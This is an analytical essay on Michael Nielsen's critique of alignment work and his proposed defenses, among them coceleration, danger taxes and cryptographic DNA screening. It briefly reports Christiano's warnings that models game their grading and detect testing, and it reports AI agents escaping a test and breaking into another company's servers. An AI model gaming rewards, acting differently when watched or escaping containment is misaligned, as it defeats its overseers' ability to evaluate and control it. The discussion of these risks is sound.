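A simple calculation shows what Nielsen's harsher charge requires. It is an illustration and does not come from him, and the numbers are invented. Let L be the chance that humans lose control of ASI, and M the chance of ruin if they keep control. If loss of control also counts as ruin, the total risk is

L + (1 − L) × M.

If L and M are both 20 per cent, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36 per cent. Suppose alignment work halves L to 10 per cent but also brings ASI forward, which raises M because the world has less time to prepare. The total is then 0.1 + 0.9 × M, so alignment work does net harm only if M rises above about 29 per cent.

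A rise from 20 to 29 per cent looks implausible if Christiano is right that a major acceleration amounts to a few weeks, because the world could not build that much protection in that time. The rise is easier to believe if alignment work as a whole has saved the industry years.

The result also depends on how well alignment works. If it cut L only from 20 to 18 per cent, a rise in M to about 22 per cent would cancel the benefit. If M were already 60 per cent, halving L would do net good only if M stayed below about 64 per cent. People who share Nielsen's fear of recipes for ruin therefore have more reason to worry about speed.

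The formula leaves out other ways alignment could change M. An aligned ASI might help people build defenses, or decline to help with weapons, and either would lower M. But well-behaved ASIs might spread more widely and give more people power, which would raise M.

### Is alignment work well supplied?

Nielsen's advice to work on something else assumes that companies will pay for alignment anyway. That assumption weakens his claim that alignment researchers add to the danger. If a company would quickly replace any alignment researcher who left, that researcher adds little to safety but also does little to speed up AI development. The claim is stronger when applied to pioneers, whose work nobody else was about to do, and to the field as a whole.

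Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has since given reasons to doubt that enough of the right work is being done. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. According to Field, in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported that he put the three-year risk near 50 per cent if the companies failed to act.

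In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from that month, Christiano said he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He expected better grading to help for the next few generations of models. After that, he hoped AI systems would work out the solution themselves.

If he is right, companies are paying for a great deal of alignment work but not getting the kind that matters most. Customers notice when a chatbot is rude or useless, but they cannot see whether it would behave differently with more power. Christiano also warned in Toronto that models can detect when people are testing them (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Companies may therefore have too little commercial reason to solve the hardest part of alignment. If the illustration used his figures, with L starting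 at 50 per cent and M at 20, halving L would do net harm only if M rose above about 47 per cent.

Christiano's warning helps Nielsen in another way, though. Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, now thinks that research inside the companies cannot be relied on to keep up with the systems they are building. He wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Nielsen also thinks a pause or slowdown is worth working for.

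A dispute at OpenAI bears on which safety work companies will support. In October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI gave few details, but said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

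The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR as an outside evaluator after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

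The public evidence does not show who is right. If OpenAI is right, the case shows little about how companies treat safety work. If the researchers are right, a company that pays for alignment got rid of people whose safety work conflicted with its near-term interests. That would support Nielsen's distrust of safety that depends on commercial motives. It would also mean that some work inside AI companies, such as monitoring models and helping outside investigators, is the kind he thinks the market neglects. His advice to leave alignment to the companies would not apply to that work.

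## What defenses does Nielsen propose instead?

Nielsen wants to replace the usual alignment problem with a broader one. In the 2026 talk, Nielsen says a civilization needs a way to keep supplying enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values. Stopping AI systems from going rogue is only one part of this. No society can solve the problem permanently, because each powerful new technology raises it again. Even ASIs that had wiped out humanity would have to worry about newer and stronger systems turning on them.

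In the January 2024 notes, Nielsen asked how a liberal society could "strongly" prioritize protective technologies without giving up its liberal values. He considered writing "absolutely" instead, but feared that a culture that put safety above everything else would harm itself in the long run. He also tried asking only that society keep its risks manageable, but found this too vague to be useful. His later wording still leaves open how much safety is enough and which values a society must never trade away for safety.

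### When markets supply safety

Nielsen uses "safety loop" to mean the process by which a society notices a harm and corrects the technology that caused it. The loop works well when customers suffer the harm themselves and can see it. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in 1952 and soon suffered three fatal break-ups in mid-air. Sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned from the crashes and built safer jets. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in the past 50 years.

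In the 2026 talk, Nielsen at first blamed the Comet's accidents on its square windows. He added a correction on March 16, 2026, after a reader told him this was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report. De Havilland did strengthen the cabin, the windows and other openings to reduce metal fatigue. The correction doesn't affect his point that everyone could see the danger and the industry had a strong commercial reason to remove it.

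The loop works badly when harm is delayed, spread thinly or borne by other people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These protected customers but damaged the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists took decades to understand the damage, and it fell on everyone, so no customer had much reason to demand a different refrigerator. Governments eventually responded with the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the first treaties that every UN member state ratified. Nielsen notes that commercial interest helped here too, because DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from selling them.

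In an interview with Sina (2025), *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology*, Nielsen recalled that the ozone hole was a huge concern in Australia, where he grew up, and that many people hadn't expected the world to solve it. He was also amazed at how far countries had agreed to limit chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and said he didn't fully understand why they had.

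Nielsen thinks markets will supply some of the safety that ASI needs, including most alignment work. But he expects many of ASI's harms to stay hidden for a long time and to have no single company to blame. The ozone treaties are only a partly encouraging precedent for dealing with such harms. Scientists could measure the loss of ozone, whereas experts still disagree about whether ASI threatens humanity at all. The biggest manufacturer of ozone-depleting chemicals also had something else to sell, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for its main product.

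### What fire protection costs

Nielsen's model for defense outside the system is fire protection, which is expensive. In the June 2025 postscript, Nielsen cites an estimate from the National Fire Protection Association that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire and lost $55 billion to it. That is about five dollars of protection for every dollar of loss, and together the two came to roughly 1.9 per cent of the country's output. (In the 2026 talk, Nielsen gives more than $300 billion for fire safety alone, apparently because he adds in the losses.)

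People rarely notice this spending because much of it goes into buildings. Nielsen thinks buildings could be made to protect people against disease in a similar way. He credits Carl Shulman with the observation that high-containment laboratory space costs only a few times as much as San Francisco property. Society might therefore be able to afford much safer buildings everywhere if biological disasters became common enough. Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the company Red Queen Bio, more speculatively suggests a wearable device that would detect germs and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time.

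People developed defenses against fire over thousands of years, learning from countless fires that each destroyed only a small part of the world. They could not learn this way from a recipe for ruin, and a dominant recipe would defeat almost any defense. Nielsen accepts that good protection in most fields would not be enough if one field proved too difficult to protect.

### Which technologies are defensive?

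Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. The idea is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that bans on profitable technologies could work. Nielsen is more hopeful, and compares such bans to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar.

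It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Many analysts argued that the missile shield Ronald Reagan planned in the 1980s, though it seemed defensive, would make the United States less afraid of retaliation and so more willing to strike first. It might also have provoked the Soviet Union into doing something rash. Conversely, nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and strike back can devastate a country, yet their purpose is to deter anyone from attacking. Nielsen thinks that whether a weapon is defensive may depend on a country's institutions and military doctrine as much as on the weapon itself.

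Bostrom's own list shows how hard it is to decide which technologies are defensive. In 2002 he recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it would help people build defenses against self-copying nanomachines. He also counted surveillance as a way to reduce risk, though many people regard it as a tool of tyranny. Nielsen wonders whether people classify technologies according to the dangers they happen to hear about. He worries that funders could pay for "defensive" work that makes matters worse, and wants independent people with different views to keep reassessing it. The category works best for familiar technologies such as flame-retardant building materials, but the policy is meant to guide decisions about unfamiliar ones.

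### d/acc and coceleration

The "d" in Buterin's d/acc can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin distrusts plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme power, and argues that places that are easy to defend tend to be freer. His main example is Switzerland. In nine Twitter polls, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting any single organization monopolize it. Nielsen sympathizes with the respondents, but points out that Buterin's followers were likely to favor decentralization anyway.

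Besides lacking an answer to recipes for ruin, d/acc lacks an account of how to make protective work profitable. Nielsen's example is the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He also doubts that spreading technology spreads power very far. In principle anyone can modify an open-source web browser, but hardly anyone has the skill and time to do it.

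Nielsen's own proposal, coceleration, is to develop safety and capabilities together, on condition that safety stays sufficient. Buterin wants to favour particular kinds of technology, whereas coceleration would allow even ASI as long as safety kept up. It also puts more weight on the safety that companies have no commercial reason to provide. In the December 2024 essay, Nielsen recalls that his instinct was to slow AI down when he began studying the problem 18 months earlier, but that he had since become more sympathetic to coceleration. He does not explain who would decide whether safety was sufficient, or who would stop development if it was not, so any AI company could describe its existing plans as coceleration.

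### A tax on danger

Economists often recommend taxing a harmful activity by roughly the cost of the damage it does to others. Nielsen suggested such a tax on AI in the December 2023 notes. If dangerous systems cost more to sell, companies would have a commercial reason to provide the safety they now neglect. For an ASI that could wipe out humanity, the correct tax would be practically unlimited.

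Carbon taxes show how hard it is to set the rate of a danger tax. Engineers can measure how much carbon dioxide a power station emits, but the official US estimate of the damage from each tonne was about $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. As Nielsen points out, even the two Democratic administrations differed fourfold. AI would be much harder to assess because its worst dangers may be hidden. The physics discoveries of 1901 to 1932 led to nuclear weapons, but they looked beneficial at the time, so a danger tax on physics would have raised almost nothing.

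Nielsen therefore suggests starting with narrow taxes, such as one on security flaws and one on misinformation. He admits that harmless users would pay for damage that others do. He thinks this is less unfair than it sounds, because their money also helps fund later, possibly more dangerous systems. A tax would have less effect on armies, which do not need to make a profit. Governments built nuclear weapons without a consumer market, and Nielsen thinks the same could happen with ASI.

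### Can surveillance protect freedom?

Nielsen's most ambitious proposal is provably beneficial surveillance, which he calls "an idea of last resort". Bostrom had imagined preventing catastrophes by making everyone wear a monitoring device, with officers watching for suspicious behaviour. Nielsen asks whether monitoring could be strong enough to prevent catastrophes and still protect people's liberties. By "provably" he means that the design itself should provide very strong guarantees, so that nobody has to trust the officials who run it. He does not mean that anyone could prove mathematically that the whole system was safe. He regards search warrants and the separation of powers as early steps in this direction.

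His most detailed example is the screening of DNA orders. Researchers can send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. A consortium of companies that does most of this work checks each customer and compares each order with a database of dangerous germs. If someone without permission orders a sequence too similar to a dangerous germ's, the company refuses and reports the order to the police. Companies in the consortium also keep records of orders for at least eight years. These records could reveal a customer's research plans and are a tempting target for hackers and spies.

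Nielsen describes three ways cryptography could protect both customers and the public. SecureDNA, a research collaboration, has already built some of them into a prototype.

- The company encrypts the order before sending it for screening, so the screening service can check it without learning the sequence.
- The company keeps an encrypted record that nobody can routinely read. If a new germ later caused an outbreak, investigators could check the records for a match. An independent authority could then supply a key to identify the customer, much as a judge issues a search warrant.
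- The list of dangerous sequences also stays encrypted, so specialists can update it without showing it to anyone who might misuse it.

This design would separate powers that a single organization would otherwise hold. The screening service could not steal research, and investigators could not browse orders at will. Nuclear weapons inspectors could use related methods to check a warhead without learning how it works. Nielsen adds that cryptography cannot stop someone with a gun from forcing a person to hand over a key.

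Many people tell Nielsen that surveillance on the scale he has in mind always leads to tyranny. He takes this seriously, and cites Stalin's purges and the Stasi, the East German secret police. He replies that the objection cannot apply to provably beneficial surveillance, since a tyrannical system would not be beneficial. That is true by definition, but it does not show that anyone could build a provably beneficial system. In the 2026 talk, Nielsen concedes that nobody can do so with current understanding. He argues that the research is still worthwhile because governments already extend surveillance after each crisis, often under rules designed by the police or other powerful bodies.

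Even well-designed monitoring could fail in other ways. People who watch for danger may not recognize it. A general who knew only 19th-century physics could have toured the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, without understanding why it was processing so much uranium. The watchers can also be dangerous themselves. Bruce Ivins, an army biodefense researcher, helped investigate the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI later concluded that he had sent them.

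DNA screening may also be easier than other kinds of monitoring, because orders pass through a fairly small number of companies, which can check them for a known kind of danger. Watching for recipes for ruin that nobody has yet imagined would mean monitoring far more of what people do, with much less idea of what to look for.

### What should people do now?

In the June 2025 postscript, Nielsen offers a test for anyone choosing what to work on: whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defense. He thinks the second kind of work is nearly always the better choice for one more person. He admits the test is hard to apply, because defensive work will depend more and more on AI, and paying for AI strengthens the companies. He says he struggles with this day to day.

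Nielsen now supports a pause or slowdown, though in November 2023 he wrote that he shared Buterin's unease about arguments for slowing down technology. He disputes the claim that China would never slow down, pointing out that it banned leaded petrol out of self-interest, not because the United States threatened it. If ASI endangers everyone, China has its own reason to be careful. But the comparison depends on China's leaders agreeing about the danger, and leaded petrol offered no military advantage.

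Nielsen has moved, hesitantly, toward supporting open-source AI. In December 2023 he suggested taxing companies for the harm done by open models they had released. A year later he weakly believed that open models probably made the world safer, as long as several companies and governments were building closed ones, because outsiders could study the open models and warn the public. By June 2025 he was "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of opening even the most advanced models, partly because companies control who may test closed ones. His support for open models is in tension with his argument that people can easily remove a model's guardrails once they have its weights. In February 2026 he criticized the Arc Institute for releasing a biology model with safeguards that could be removed this way, and wrote that this was not "a serious approach to safety".

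These choices are part of a larger one between two kinds of future. In a "posthuman" world, people would keep developing ASI and other powerful technologies, gradually hand over much of their power to new kinds of minds, and increasingly rely on those minds for safety. In a "precautionary" world, they would slow down radically and limit ASI, synthetic biology and other destabilizing technologies. Nielsen at first preferred the precautionary world but now sees serious dangers in both. He would choose the posthuman one if he trusted the organizations building it to put non-market safety first, but he doesn't. He proposes starting with the many useful steps that would help in either world. He admits that he has said much less about how a precautionary world would work, or whether it would eventually stagnate and collapse.

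A LessWrong commenter who had once known Nielsen had trouble working out what he was advocating. That complaint is fair to the April 2025 essay, which named differential technological development, d/acc and coceleration without defining them, though his earlier essays do define them. The complaint is harder to answer if it means that the proposals do not add up to a plan. Nielsen's answer to what should be done instead of alignment begins "I wish I knew", and in 2026 he wrote that nobody was close to having a full programme. He wants people to develop ideas now because a disaster could suddenly make governments willing to try proposals that seem unrealistic today.

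### The record so far

When Nielsen described DNA screening in December 2024, it relied mainly on standards that companies adopted voluntarily. Governments have since become more involved. In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the government's 2024 screening framework. It also required agencies to make sure the researchers they fund buy DNA from companies that follow the new version.

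Some money for defense now comes from the AI industry. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that its foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes protecting hospitals, power grids and banks from the risks of AI. This is close to what Nielsen means by external alignment. The result on his test is mixed, because the money could build defenses across society but also makes them depend on the financial success of an AI company.

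Software security offers the clearest evidence of how defenders fare when AI speeds up discovery. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. It also reported that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Repairs can fall far behind. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, which counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

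Clubic reports that the share of software flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent even as discoveries have surged, which means the number of exploited flaws has grown. Software should be one of the easier things to defend, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, while rebuilding a city's ventilation or vaccinating its population takes far longer.
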